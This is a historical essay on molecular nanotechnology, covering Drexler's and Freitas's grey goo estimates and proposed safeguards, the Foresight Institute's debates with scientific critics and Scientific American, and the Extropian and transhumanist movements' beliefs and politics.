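Self-copying machines were expected to create abundance, but they also posed the best-known danger of molecular manufacturing. In the grey goo scenario, they escape control and consume the living world. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days".

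Drexler estimated the speed from a rough design. An assembler arm and its control gear would contain about a million atoms, and a simple computer about 100 million. Allowing for several arms and other parts, he reached a total below 150 million atoms, which he raised to a billion for a wide margin. Some enzymes process nearly a million molecules a second, so he assumed that an assembler could place a million atoms a second. Placing a billion atoms would then take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

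One machine making copies that did not copy themselves would produce 36 of them in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the population doubles 36 times and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, which gives the total weight at each stage:

| Time | Doublings | Total mass of the machines | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams | A few grains of sand |
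| 18 hours | 66 | 1.5 tonnes | A car |
| 29 hours | 106 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ kg | More than all the carbon in living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | 7 × 10²⁴ kg | More than the Earth |

Drexler knew the last row was impossible, and added that the bottle of chemicals feeding the machines would have "run dry long before". Doubling continues only while every machine has enough material and energy to build another. Machines made mostly of carbon would get little of it from the Earth's crust, which is only 0.03% carbon by weight. They would also run short of energy. Drexler later estimated that straightforward methods of molecular construction would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product. At that rate, building machines with the mass of the Earth would take all the sunlight that reaches the planet for about 110 million years.

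This rules out the last row of the table, but life on Earth would still end in the row above, some 32 doublings earlier, since living things supply both carbon and chemical energy. A proper answer had to show what would slow the machines down while carbon and energy were still plentiful.

### Freitas on "global ecophagy"

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, attempted that answer soon after the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning about self-copying technologies. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) used "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of an ecosystem. Merkle, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others commented on his drafts.

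He started with a worse machine than Drexler's, one of only 70 million atoms that could copy itself in 100 seconds. With nothing to slow it down, it would turn all the carbon in living things into copies of itself in a little over two hours. Freitas then looked for limits:

- Spread: machines carried by the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one place. An attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes.
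- Scarce elements: existing designs called for far more sulphur than living things contain, so gathering it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Better designs might need less.
- Energy: diamond holds more chemical energy than the living matter it would come from, so the machines might be unable to finish the job on that energy alone.
- Waste heat: building so many machines would warm the planet, and above a certain temperature they would boil or burn their own food.

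Heat was the hardest limit to avoid. Living matter has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Converting it at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 5 × 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, that is about 10¹⁶ watts, which would add about 6% to the heat the Earth receives from sunlight. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 6% more heat would raise the temperature by about 1.4% on the absolute scale, or 4°C. Freitas thought climate scientists would notice this warming immediately.

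People would notice faster machines sooner. If the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds and kept the Earth's average temperature from rising above 27°C, they would reach that limit after eating only 0.001% of living matter, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Slower machines could stay cool enough to avoid detection from above, but they would need many years, and plants might grow back as fast as the machines ate them.

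The result depends heavily on the figure for energy. Drexler had suggested that a very refined process might use only 0.1 megajoules a kilogram, a thousandth of Freitas's figure of 100. The machines could then finish in about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Freitas replied that no known design came close to such efficiency, and that early machines were unlikely to do much better than natural enzymes. Photosynthesis uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it captures, so his choice of 100 looks reasonable for a first generation, though not for every later one.

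His variations on the scenario are also less comforting than his conclusion that vigilant monitoring would allow early detection in every case. In one, solar-powered machines float in the air and feed on carbon dioxide. They would take less than two days to block 1% of sunlight, and people would then have about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. He proposed having a fleet of defensive machines ready in advance to sweep the air with microscopic nets.

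Drexler and Freitas also disagreed about how such a disaster might begin. Drexler had written that it could follow from "a simple laboratory accident". Freitas was more worried about sabotage and considered an accident highly unlikely, because a machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would be very hard to build and would take a long, deliberate effort.

### Safeguards and the case against a ban

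The simplest precaution was to build machines that could not replicate in the wild. A replicator that needs specially prepared parts or chemicals stops copying itself when its supply ends, much as an animal dies without vitamins it cannot make. Drexler noted in 1986 that this dependence would help keep machines "on a firm leash". Merkle later proposed the broadcast architecture, in which machines carry no complete instructions of their own and stop working when a central computer stops transmitting.

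Those measures protect against carelessness but not against someone who leaves them out on purpose. For that case, Drexler proposed sealed laboratories, from which researchers could take information but no machines, and "active shields", defensive machines that would patrol the environment as white blood cells do in the body.

Drexler did not think a ban would work. Every step towards the assembler would bring an immediate reward, such as a new drug, a stronger material or a faster computer, and genetic engineering and biotechnology were already taking the early steps. Companies and armies were competing for those rewards. "Barring worldwide destruction or worldwide controls", he wrote, the race would continue "whether we wish it or not". A country that withdrew would only leave the lead to others. He also expected engineers to design products on computers years before anyone could build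 them, so the first assembler would release a backlog of inventions, including weapons, with very little warning. He therefore thought it was dangerous to wait and see whether the technology arrived.

The argument depends on its claim about rewards. If research on protein drugs and computer chips is profitable but doesn't bring companies close to building an assembler, they will stop at drugs and chips, and there will be no race to the assembler. The exception for worldwide controls also matters more than Drexler's tone suggests, because in making it he concedes that governments could stop the race if they acted together.

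Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on one narrow class of machine, artificial replicators that forage for themselves. He also recommended infrared satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots and a long-term programme of research into defences. He did not propose restricting the rest of molecular manufacturing, and had good reason not to, since his defensive machines would need technology as advanced as the replicators they were meant to stop. The fear of grey goo and the proposed protection against it both assumed that someone would build an assembler, as did the hope of revival from cryonics.

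## How the Foresight Institute's circle formed and defended its views, 1986 to 1999

Drexler's early supporters were mainly programmers, engineers, entrepreneurs and space enthusiasts, many of whom met through his and Christine Peterson's Foresight Institute. Few were chemists, who were best placed to find a mistake in his case for the assembler. Drexler often asked for technical criticism but received very little in the early years, and his supporters and critics drew different conclusions from this.

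### Where members met outside scientists

Interest also grew beyond the institute's first recruits from the L5 Society. At MIT, students started a Nanotechnology Study Group in the 1980s. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, the science journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) recalled that the group's handouts, from his own time at MIT, showed atoms arranged into gears, bearings and computer parts. The members were computer scientists, and they assumed that if these designs failed, others would work. Their discussions were about what such machines would do to medicine, industry and war, so a student who doubted that the gears would turn had little to add.

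Garfinkel thought the idea appealed to programmers because it resembled their own methods. A machine that copies itself is like recursion, in which a function calls itself, and a billion assemblers working together are like a parallel computer. Drexler replied that computer scientists were engineers, who think about what people could build tomorrow, while chemists and physicists concentrate on what they can study today. Both men attributed the agreement among programmers to a shared background, but they differed over whether that background made people better judges of the idea. Drexler did concede that chemists and physicists were best placed to criticise the proposals.

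The Foresight Institute's own history and MIT Technology Review's 1999 profile of Drexler, *Moses of the Nanoworld*, show that some of the institute's activities brought in such people and others hardly did.

| Activity | Who took part | Contact with outside scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Technical conferences, from 1989 | About 150 people at the first; about 300 in 1998, more than half from research groups and laboratories | Substantial |
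| General conference, 1992 | Entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors | Limited |
| Newsletter | Supporters, including the head of a National Space Society chapter | Mostly second-hand |
| Senior Associate gatherings | Donors who had promised five years' support | Little |
| Feynman Prize, from 1993 | Seven outside judges and four insiders in the first year | Substantial, but with the goal already chosen |

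Scientists could attend the technical conferences without judging the assembler. A chemist, for example, could give a talk on protein design without mentioning self-copying machines. The first two conferences were by invitation, and the organisers hoped researchers would find collaborators outside their own fields. The donor gatherings were more like planning meetings. In November 1995 the tasks included mapping technical routes to nanotechnology, putting the institute's writings on the Web and analysing fiction about the subject.

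The prize was the best attempt to involve outsiders. The first judges included Kary Mullis, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that year, and specialists in proteins and molecular electronics. They gave $5,000 to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student who had modelled a tool for removing hydrogen atoms. But according to the Foresight Institute's 1993 newsletter, the rules gave special consideration to work "clearly leading toward" a general-purpose assembler. Nobody had asked the judges to assess whether such an assembler could be built, only to decide which entry came closest to that goal.

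The same newsletter carried a report from Japan by Tom McKendree, an engineering student who ran the National Space Society's molecular manufacturing chapter. Japanese researchers kept telling him that they would take the field seriously once somebody built one of the components Drexler had modelled. McKendree called this understandable but unwise, because the time between the first component and large-scale use might be too short for latecomers to catch up. His argument for starting early was reasonable if assemblers were feasible, but it gave the researchers no new reason to think they were.

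### Few published criticisms and many insults

The science writer Ed Regis looked for technical criticism of Drexler while writing *Nano!* (1995), his book about the movement. He concluded that almost none had been published before *Nanosystems* appeared in 1992, apart from objections by the Princeton chemist Kurt Mislow and Garfinkel's debate with Drexler in *Whole Earth Review*. Kevin Kelly, who introduced that debate, wrote that critiques of the science had been "nonexistent in the public discourse". Another exception came from inside the circle, when Fahy (1991) criticised Ralph Merkle's argument that molecular machines could restore frozen brains. Fahy's critique, *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, appeared in *Cryonics* magazine, and Merkle replied. Fahy also called Merkle's paper "impressive and seminal", and their dispute was more about an application of the technology than the assembler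 itself.

Scientists were much less restrained in conversation. Regis quotes some of them in *It's a Small, Small World*, published in Reason. Calvin Quate, an electrical engineer at Stanford, said that Drexler was "too far out" to take seriously, and Mislow compared the whole subject to science fiction. Philip Barth of Hewlett-Packard told Regis that Drexler was "a flake".

The stock objections that came with these remarks were often weak. One was that quantum uncertainty would prevent anybody from holding an atom in place. In 1989, researchers at IBM disproved this by dragging 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's initials, but they did not show that anybody could build a machine this way. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who then called himself "a fan" of Drexler, explained that the microscope's probe could only push atoms around, like a single finger on a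 table. Researchers would need a second, opposing finger to pick something up. Drexler's supporters had good evidence that some critics had dismissed the idea too quickly, but they could infer little from it about objections that nobody had yet made.

The circle also counted a lack of criticism as evidence for a claim. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed a hypertext publishing system that would link each claim to its critics, helping readers see which arguments others had refuted. According to the institute's summary, it would also show which ones had "gained credibility through the absence of effective criticism". This inference is sound if critics are likely to speak up. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a scheme contains a fatal flaw. If chemists would find and publish such a flaw nine times out of ten, their silence should raise the reader's confidence that the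 scheme has no fatal flaw from 50% to about 91%. If they would publish it only one time in twenty, the reader's confidence should rise to only about 51%.

The evidence from the period favours the lower figure. When Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists, many laughed and called the predictions impossible, while others refused to comment because they considered them science fiction. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, hesitated "to puncture their balloon" because he thought the enthusiasts were making chemistry glamorous to high-school students. James Nowick, then finishing a doctorate there, pointed out that chemists in his field could not publish predictions without results. Few of them had any professional reason to refute in detail a proposal for a machine that nobody was building.

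Online discussion made the problem worse. In November 1998 a contributor to the Extropians' email list wrote that respectable scientists did not read nanotechnology advocates, who published too little in refereed journals, and did not see their Usenet posts. This was an exaggeration, since Drexler had published an article in a leading scientific journal in 1981, but supporters did do much of their defending on the Web.

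Ridicule also made some useful objections easy for Drexler's admirers to miss. Peter Atkins, a physical chemist at Oxford, reviewed Regis's book in Times Higher Education (*Drexler*, 1995) and spent much of the review on jokes about steak and jet engines emerging from a kitchen machine. He also pointed out that some proposed parts would be too reactive or too wobbly, and that Regis's examples of progress worked on different principles from the assembler. Another chemist, Vince Rotello, told Regis that Drexler was planning a cathedral before anybody had the vaulted arch. This was a serious complaint about a missing step, but Rotello followed it with a joke about conquering the universe with warp drives.

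### The "cult of Nanotechnology" debate

In a conversation in California, Garfinkel told Stewart Brand that he did not believe in nanotechnology, and Brand invited him to explain why. In summer 1990 *Whole Earth Review* printed his critique, Drexler's reply, a second article by Garfinkel and a final answer from Drexler. Garfinkel described the MIT students as forerunners of "today's cult of Nanotechnology". He capitalized the N because, unlike biotechnology, the field had no laboratories or working devices.

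Garfinkel also objected on technical grounds, arguing that enthusiasts treated atoms like the balls and sticks of a model kit. Robert Silby, another MIT chemist, told him that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings. Garfinkel added that a robot arm could easily pick up a reactive atom but might not have the energy to release it. The arm would also have trouble finding its target, because visible light has a wavelength 50 to 100 times the size of a molecule, and the machine would probably break apart if it tried to produce X-rays.

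Drexler answered in 17 numbered points. He said that vibration was crucial to design, but that ordinary machines vibrate too, and he had calculated its effects on assembler arms and molecular computers. The arms would not need sight, because something like a conveyor belt would deliver parts already facing the right way. Molecules would drift from the surrounding fluid into matching sockets, and specialised machinery would then load them onto the belt. Each arm would hold a series of tools with standard handles, and would usually add or remove small groups of atoms instead of single ones.

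The sharpest exchange concerned a ring of four atoms in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer. Danheiser had told Garfinkel that some of the proposed structures "can't possibly exist". Drexler replied that such a ring is unstable in a flask because it reacts with other molecules it meets. Chemists can preserve it in extreme cold, but it starts to react when warmed to 25 degrees above absolute zero. Inside a machine, he argued, the surrounding parts would hold each ring in place and prevent two of them from meeting in the position they need to react. Drexler telephoned Danheiser and reported that Danheiser agreed.

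Garfinkel was not persuaded, and wrote that a slight mechanical jolt might set the rings off. Drexler had the better argument here, because he could name the reaction and say what would prevent it. He was less convincing about the arm. Garfinkel had asked how a limited range of tools could build a wide variety of products when living cells need a special protein for nearly every molecular fragment. Drexler replied that it would happen much as it does in chemical synthesis, living organisms and home workshops. That did not answer the question, because Garfinkel had just cited living organisms as evidence against him.

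Garfinkel also complained that no criticism of a particular structure could succeed, because Drexler could always propose another arrangement of atoms. Drexler replied, fairly, that he intended his designs only to show that machines with certain abilities were possible, so a flaw in one design would not disprove the idea. But this reply, like his original argument, left the burden of proof on his critics.

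In his last article, Drexler wrote that he had yet to meet a major technical criticism of the core ideas "that does not evaporate once it is examined". The conversation with Danheiser supports this claim for one ring of atoms, but it does not settle the question about tools, which Drexler had answered only by analogy.

Drexler's conduct does not fit the picture of a cult leader. He wrote that people should be especially sceptical of ideas they want to believe, and that he urged audiences to be "harshly critical" of anything called nanotechnology, "starting with my own". He had asked an organic chemist to check the disputed structures before he published them. He also complained that critics did not know his calculations. In 1990 that was partly his own fault, because several of his answers were available only in a Stanford course or in conference proceedings. The complaint became much fairer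 in 1992, when anyone could buy *Nanosystems*.

### The fight with *Scientific American*

In April 1996 *Scientific American* published *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), a six-page news story about the institute's latest conference and the wider field. Stix called people who expected global abundance from manipulating atoms "Nanoists", and contrasted their "prophecy" with the doubts of working researchers. Readers complained that he had called people at the conference acolytes and likened Drexler to a cartoon character. He ended with Richard Feynman's phrase "cargo cult science", his term for work that imitates the outward forms of science but lacks its substance. This was especially provocative because Drexler's supporters regarded Feynman as the founder of their field.

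Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* gives the circle's side of what followed:

- 19 March: The institute put Merkle's rebuttal of the entire story on the Web.
- 5 April: The magazine demanded that the institute stop quoting the story online and said that the proper way to comment was a letter to the editor. The institute replied that its quotations were fair use.
- 10 May: John Rennie, the editor-in-chief, responded to the rebuttal. Drexler and Merkle complained that he still offered no technical argument.
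- Late May: The magazine published a new Web article with links to nanotechnology research, including work at Caltech, IBM and the Naval Research Laboratory.
- August: The magazine printed four letters, three of them critical of the story.

The institute also posted supporters' letters to the magazine, listing 17 writers. At least five were emails with the address of its rebuttal page in their headers, which suggests that the writers sent them while reading that page. The writers included several employees of computer companies, as well as Marc Arnold and James Von Ehr, who had funded a $250,000 prize for the first working nanoscale robot arm and computer. The campaign was therefore partly organised, but Don Klemencic wrote that he had sent his letter before reading the institute's response.

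The strongest letter came from Carl Feynman, Richard's son, who had talked with his father at length about nanotechnology. He argued that calling the analysis of unbuilt machines "cargo cult science" was as absurd as calling astronautics the same thing before Sputnik. He was not neutral, since he had helped write the conditions for the prize, but he was right that Stix had used his father's words against an idea his father had thought physically possible.

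In other letters kept by the Foresight Institute, some supporters drew conclusions from poor criticism. Klemencic wrote that if this was the best Stix could do in six pages, nobody had yet identified a strong technical obstacle. He was treating a journalist's failure to find a refutation as evidence that none existed. Robert Alfieri, who worked at Silicon Graphics, said that the only barrier was a "bootstrapping problem", meaning how to build the first assembler without already having one. He thought that modest funding and a few clever people would solve it. The chemist George Whitesides had said that nobody knew how to build that first assembler.

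In the better letters, readers asked for the technical claims to be tested. Kyle Cochran of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory listed questions about stable structures, heat and intermediate stages of construction, and proposed a series of debates with researchers from related fields. Another reader asked whether Stix had looked at *Nanosystems*. These were fair requests of a science magazine, and a detailed answer from hostile chemists would have helped the institute's members too.

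The institute said that the May article "amounts to a correction", but this was an overstatement. In August the editors still told readers that they would find "little in the way of specific cited errors" in Merkle's critique. The magazine had given more space to researchers in the field and to its own critics, but it did not withdraw the story. In April 1997 it ran a friendlier Web article about simulations at a NASA laboratory. The article described molecular machine parts as "certainly plausible", but the parts had still only been simulated, not built.

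### The charge that Drexler would not revise his picture

By November 1998 the institute's conference had attracted the scientists it had long wanted. Steven Chu, who had just won a Nobel Prize for work on manipulating atoms, gave the main address, and other speakers discussed carbon tubes, molecular wires and the motors inside living cells. But MIT Technology Review found the enthusiasts and the researchers "floating past each other", with each group largely unaware of the other's ideas. In 1993 the institute's newsletter had welcomed Smalley as someone who used the word "nanotechnology" the way the institute did. He now said that Drexler was "almost a bystander" at his own meetings, and he later became Drexler's best-known scientific opponent.

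The profile reported the criticism that Drexler had "steadfastly refused" to change his picture of a miniature robotic world as scientists learned more about matter at this scale. Drexler declined to be interviewed, but Merkle answered for him that self-copying assemblers with robotic arms were still the most likely route. Merkle said that computer scientists were comfortable with the idea because "You can do it on a computer", and admitted that convincing many chemists and physicists would take time. This was a weak defence, because the chemists doubted that atoms would behave as the computer models assumed.

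The charge was only partly fair. Drexler had already said in his reply to Garfinkel that using general-purpose assemblers to produce goods in quantity would make no sense, because specialised production lines would do most of the manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's history describes a further change, from swarms of microscopic assemblers to a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven. Drexler was willing to change the factory's layout, but he kept the principle his critics doubted most, that machinery would guide reactive molecules into place.

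Supporters on the Extropians' list debated a similar accusation that month, after a sceptical interview in the same magazine. In the thread *Skeptical MIT Tech Review Interview*, Peter McCluskey (1998) denied that enthusiasts rejected all criticism, arguing that they respected people who thought nanotechnology undesirable because of grey goo. This was true, but those critics already believed that the machines would work. McCluskey found Drexler's estimate of 10 to 25 years for the first assembler reasonable, but had seen no serious published analysis behind it. Drexler himself had told a Senate subcommittee in 1992 that he could calculate how molecular machines would behave but not how fast a research programme would advance. Another poster replied to McCluskey that futurology was not a science and had no tested way to assign probabilities to the future. Members could evidently disagree in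 public about timing, even when they shared Drexler's confidence that the machines would work.

At the 1998 conference, Drexler gave an angry lunchtime speech and said there was "no controversy" about who was right. He said he had asked for technical criticisms and had found no one whose arguments stood up. Nobody rose to argue with him, but one researcher told the magazine afterwards, "I don't believe in anyone's utopia."

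## The Extropians and their combined programme, 1988 to 2006

Two graduate students in Los Angeles built a philosophy that combined the proposed technology Drexler's circle was defending with cryonics, space settlement and free markets. They were Max More, an English philosopher formerly named Max O'Connor, and Tom Bell, who used the pen name Tom Morrow. Bell coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The Extropians wrote out their common beliefs and revised them in public, so we can see which ones they argued for and which they simply adopted along with the rest.

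### The magazine and the principles

*Extropy* ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine's articles, shows that the second issue included a column of nanotechnology news, a piece co-written by Keith Henson and a review of a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected robots to supersede people. Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* lists articles on electronic cash, molecular computers and technological self-transformation in a 1993 issue.

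The programme included politics from the start. Hughes reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that the first issue listed libertarian politics among the magazine's topics. In 1991 Morrow wrote about "privately produced law", the idea that a society could have law without a state.

More set out the shared creed in successive versions of a short document. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, gave five principles, which members could remember as BEST DO IT SO, according to the Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Principles of Extropy*:

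- Boundless Expansion: more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and expansion into the universe.
- Self-Transformation: continual self-improvement, including changes to the body and brain.
- Dynamic Optimism: positive expectations that lead to action.
- Intelligent Technology: the use of science to overcome natural limits.
- Spontaneous Order: voluntary, decentralised cooperation in place of central planning.

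These are mostly values, but More also made forecasts in the text under the headings. He wrote that people would leave the Earth and live throughout the cosmos, and that genetic engineering, AI and other technologies would transform life in the "coming years and decades". He thought society was evolving away from democracy towards a "polycentric system of distributed power". His reading list included Drexler's *Engines of Creation* alongside Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's case for a society without government, although he warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it.

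### Which links were arguments

In *The Tomorrow People*, a profile of the movement for the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) reports that More discovered science fiction, anarchism, libertarianism and life extension in his teens. By his own account, More associated them because they seemed to him to share a theme of overcoming limits: "individual freedom, freedom from gravity, freedom from death". Sharing a theme does not make evidence for one idea evidence for another, so a successful rocket would not show that ageing can be cured or that taxes should be lower.

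The connection between life extension and cryonics was much closer. Someone who expects a cure for ageing but may die before it arrives has a reason to arrange to be frozen. The *Principles* described this preservation, which it called "biostasis", as an interim measure, and the transfer of personalities into better bodies as a long-term possibility. Drexler's machines were supposed to revive those who had been frozen. People who planned to live for centuries also had a personal stake in the distant future. More told McClellan that Extropians cared about the environment for their own sake, because they expected to return to Earth after going into space.

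This reasoning explains why a person with a cryonics contract would hope that assemblers were possible, but gives no reason to expect that they are. Cryonics was a common way into the movement, so many members were already relying on assemblers before they heard the rest of the programme.

The Extropians' distrust of regulators followed fairly directly from their goal of self-transformation. People who want to try experimental drugs or implants will object to officials who can forbid their use, and More opposed any use of state power to impose judgments about safety and effectiveness. This argument supports a right to experiment on oneself, but not his proposal to turn the oceans and the air into private property. He defended that proposal separately, arguing that people pollute what nobody owns.

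The Extropians connected space and nanotechnology to markets through the old dispute about limits to growth. Max More argued that when a material becomes scarce its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes, while new technologies and migration into space enlarge the supply. This added a price system to O'Neill's answer to *The Limits to Growth*. The argument is serious, but it depends only on ordinary markets, which already existed in countries with large governments.

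The Extropians' more radical politics rested on the idea of spontaneous order. The *Principles* pointed out that evolution, ecosystems and brains all produce complex order without a planner, and presented the free market as another example. More told McClellan that research on complexity suggested a need for "a system without people in the middle" setting prices and allocating resources. But evolution also produced parasites, so the analogy shows only that order can arise without a planner, not that it will be good for the people living in it. More also held that no group of experts could understand "the endless complexity of an economy and society", which raised a problem for his own confident forecasts of where technology and society were heading over several decades.

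Unlike the other links, dynamic optimism made a hopeful temperament part of being an Extropian. The *Principles* also asked members to reject blind faith and learn from their errors, and More insisted that optimists had to act instead of waiting for rescue. Even so, a group that recruits optimists will tend to agree on hopeful forecasts about unrelated technologies before anyone has examined the evidence. In a 1991–92 article, whose abstract appeared in a 1998 post to the mailing list, Morrow proposed building a place where Extropians could live by their principles, to protect their hopes "from apathy and doubt". That may be good for morale, but people who are protected from doubt are less likely to find out that a forecast is wrong.

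### Debate on the mailing list

The movement was small and existed mainly online. In 1995 it had about 360 paying members and another 500 people on the list, and its institute was an office in More's apartment. By 2002 thousands had subscribed at some point, but Hughes says most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one. In a poll early that year, more than 80% of respondents were male and more than half were under 30.

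Members could influence the principles. In August 1996 More said he might reduce them to four, crediting a member, Peter Voss, with the observation that people struggle to remember more than four or five items. He also told the mailing list that he would replace Spontaneous Order with Self-Ownership. The following month he explained that the new principle would include free markets, personal responsibility and respect for others.

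By then some members had noticed how loosely the idea of spontaneous order connected science to politics. Jeff Dee wrote that the phrase first made him think of evolution and complexity theory, but that Extropians generally seemed to use it for a kind of society. In the same exchange Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, agreed that this application interested many members most, and reminded them that the idea also had implications for AI and medicine.

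*Extropians*, an index of 1,633 messages from about August 2000, shows members discussing gun laws, genetically modified crops, Rand's philosophy and whether intellectual property was obsolete. The message titles about life extension mostly concerned methods, such as supplements and cholesterol drugs, and those about nanotechnology concerned government funding, laboratory progress and possible routes to it. No title was directly about whether assemblers were possible or whether a much longer life was desirable. Titles are a crude guide, since people can disagree about anything inside a thread, and members had disputed Drexler's dates in 1998. But the index fits a group that argued freely about politics and methods and less often about whether its main technologies would work.

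Hughes says that people on the list often made abusive attacks on divergent views, and that some women left over an "adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argumentation". He opposed the majority's politics, so he had reason to emphasise this. If he is right, such departures would have made opinion on the list more uniform even if nobody changed their mind.

### Robin Hanson's idea futures

Robin Hanson proposed making such debates more disciplined through "idea futures", a market in which people would buy and sell contracts on disputed claims. Suppose a contract pays $1 if somebody builds an assembler by a given date and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30%. A member who thinks the chance is 60% can buy at that price and expect to gain 30 cents on each contract, and such purchases push the price up. If somebody keeps announcing that assemblers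 are near but won't buy at 30 cents, the others have some reason to doubt how firmly that person believes it. Extropians could trade with play money, which put their reputations at stake more than their savings.

The proposal applied the movement's economics to its own forecasts. Max More had written that market prices were "signals that embody more information than any person or organization could ever gather". If so, a market price on a forecast about nanotechnology should have been more trustworthy than an essay by any one enthusiast, including More.

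Idea futures could also have measured how strongly traders thought the forecasts in the bundle depended on one another. For example, a $1 contract on assemblers might trade at 40 cents and one on the revival of a cryonics patient at 20 cents. A $1 contract that pays only if both happen should then trade at 8 cents if the two events are unrelated, and at 20 cents if revival is impossible without assemblers.

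McClellan mentions the scheme but gives no prices for nanotechnology or AI. Even a full set of prices would need careful interpretation. Traders lose little by backing a favourite idea with play money, and distant dates distort prices in real-money markets. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 20 years is worth only about 38 cents today, so a contract paying a dollar then would trade at about that price even if the event were certain to happen, unless the market paid interest on the money staked.

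Hanson later extended the idea to government, with voters choosing the goals and markets estimating which policies would achieve them. The index of 2000 includes threads titled "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs", which was his slogan, and "Do we differ more on values or facts?" A market could help only with disagreements about facts, but much of the Extropians' next quarrel was about values.

### Transhumanism without libertarian politics

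Nick Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) with collaborators in Europe and the United States, and it attracted people who wanted the technology without the politics. Hughes dates its founding to 1997, Bostrom to 1998. Its declaration endorsed no party or political programme, warned that advanced technology could cause human extinction, and included the well-being of all sentient creatures among its aims. Its list of frequently asked questions suggested that if only the rich could afford to enhance their intelligence, a society that found this unacceptable could use taxes and free services to spread the benefits. Max More helped with these documents, and the Extropy Institute affiliated with the association after what Hughes calls a tense initial reception.

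More was already softening his politics. The next version of the creed, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), replaced Spontaneous Order and the planned Self-Ownership with two principles called Open Society and Self-Direction. It also stated that it deliberately did not specify "particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions". *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) repeated the disclaimer with "policies" in place of "conclusions", and told readers that they could accept or reject each principle separately.

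| Subject | 1996 | 1998 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of society | Free markets and shared, decentralised power | "numerous types of open social orders" | Numerous types of open society |
| What can remove limits on resources | Biotechnology, nanotechnology and space, "in conjunction with a free market system" | Biotechnology, nanotechnology and space | The same, plus information technology |
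| Life beyond the Earth | The future "will bring" it | "We expect" it | It is "likely" |
| Human lifespan | "unlimited" | "indefinite" | "open-ended" |

More removed the free market from the passage on resources but kept the technologies and his conclusion that they could overcome scarcity. He grew more cautious about the technologies too, but changed those claims much less. In the 1998 version, he also removed a sentence saying that some Extropians expected a singularity.

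The new document's readers remained largely libertarian. In the poll from early 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and 15% preferred another political vision, usually one with a minimal state. Hughes also noticed that More's recommended reading on economics still leaned heavily towards anarcho-capitalism, the view that private firms should replace government.

The quarrel became open in January 2002, when Hughes showed the list an early version of his paper. In the abstract, as Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted it in his reply, Hughes wrote that transhumanism had to distance itself from its "anarcho-capitalist roots". Natasha Vita-More, an artist who was married to More and helped lead the institute, rejected the description of the movement's politics as militant libertarianism. She stressed the movement's varied origins and named the futurist FM-2030, who had argued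 for world government. In another message, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that Extropians usually dismissed catastrophic risks. Sandberg disagreed with Hughes's conclusions but called the paper important because it started a more formal debate.

One objection concerned which beliefs belonged together. Replying to Hughes, a member argued that the WTA had kept a libertarian claim at its core, the moral right to transform oneself, and asked whether it was bringing libertarianism in "through the back door". That claim was the part of the politics with the best argument behind it, since a movement for human enhancement can hardly do without some freedom to use enhancements. But a social democrat can accept that freedom and also want the state to pay for the treatment, a position the WTA's own documents allowed.

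Some transhumanists held politics that both sides of this quarrel rejected. Hughes reports that in 2000 members found neo-Nazi propaganda on a website in a network of transhumanist sites. The WTA voted in 2002 to declare doctrines of racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism.

### What the member surveys found

The best evidence on members' politics comes from two WTA surveys. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, says that more than 1,100 members responded to them, with 45% of the membership living in the United States. He dates the surveys to 2004 and 2005, but Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, gives 2003 for the first. He posted the political results to the Extropians' list to answer a complaint that the association was socialist. Adding up his detailed categories gives these shares:

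| How members described their politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, including European liberals and anarcho-capitalists | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist, including libertarian socialists and left anarchists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, including greens, social democrats and US-style liberals | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative or far right | 4% | 2% |
| In favour of some future political system | 8% | 10% |
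| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Hughes was a member of the Democratic Socialists of America and ran the WTA, so he had an interest in how people read these numbers. His groupings affect the totals. Moving the libertarian socialists, 7% in both years, into the libertarian group would raise that group to about 30%, still far below the 56% on the Extropians' list, although the two polls used different categories.

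People choose which groups to join, and Bostrom had designed the WTA to attract those whom the Extropians put off, so the gap doesn't show that libertarians changed their minds. The surveys do show that hundreds of people supported human enhancement while holding very different politics. A 2012 survey by Terasem, another transhumanist organisation, received 818 responses and found the same pattern. IEET, a think tank where Hughes was an officer, reported that the respondents were alike in almost every category except politics, where no view had an overwhelming majority.

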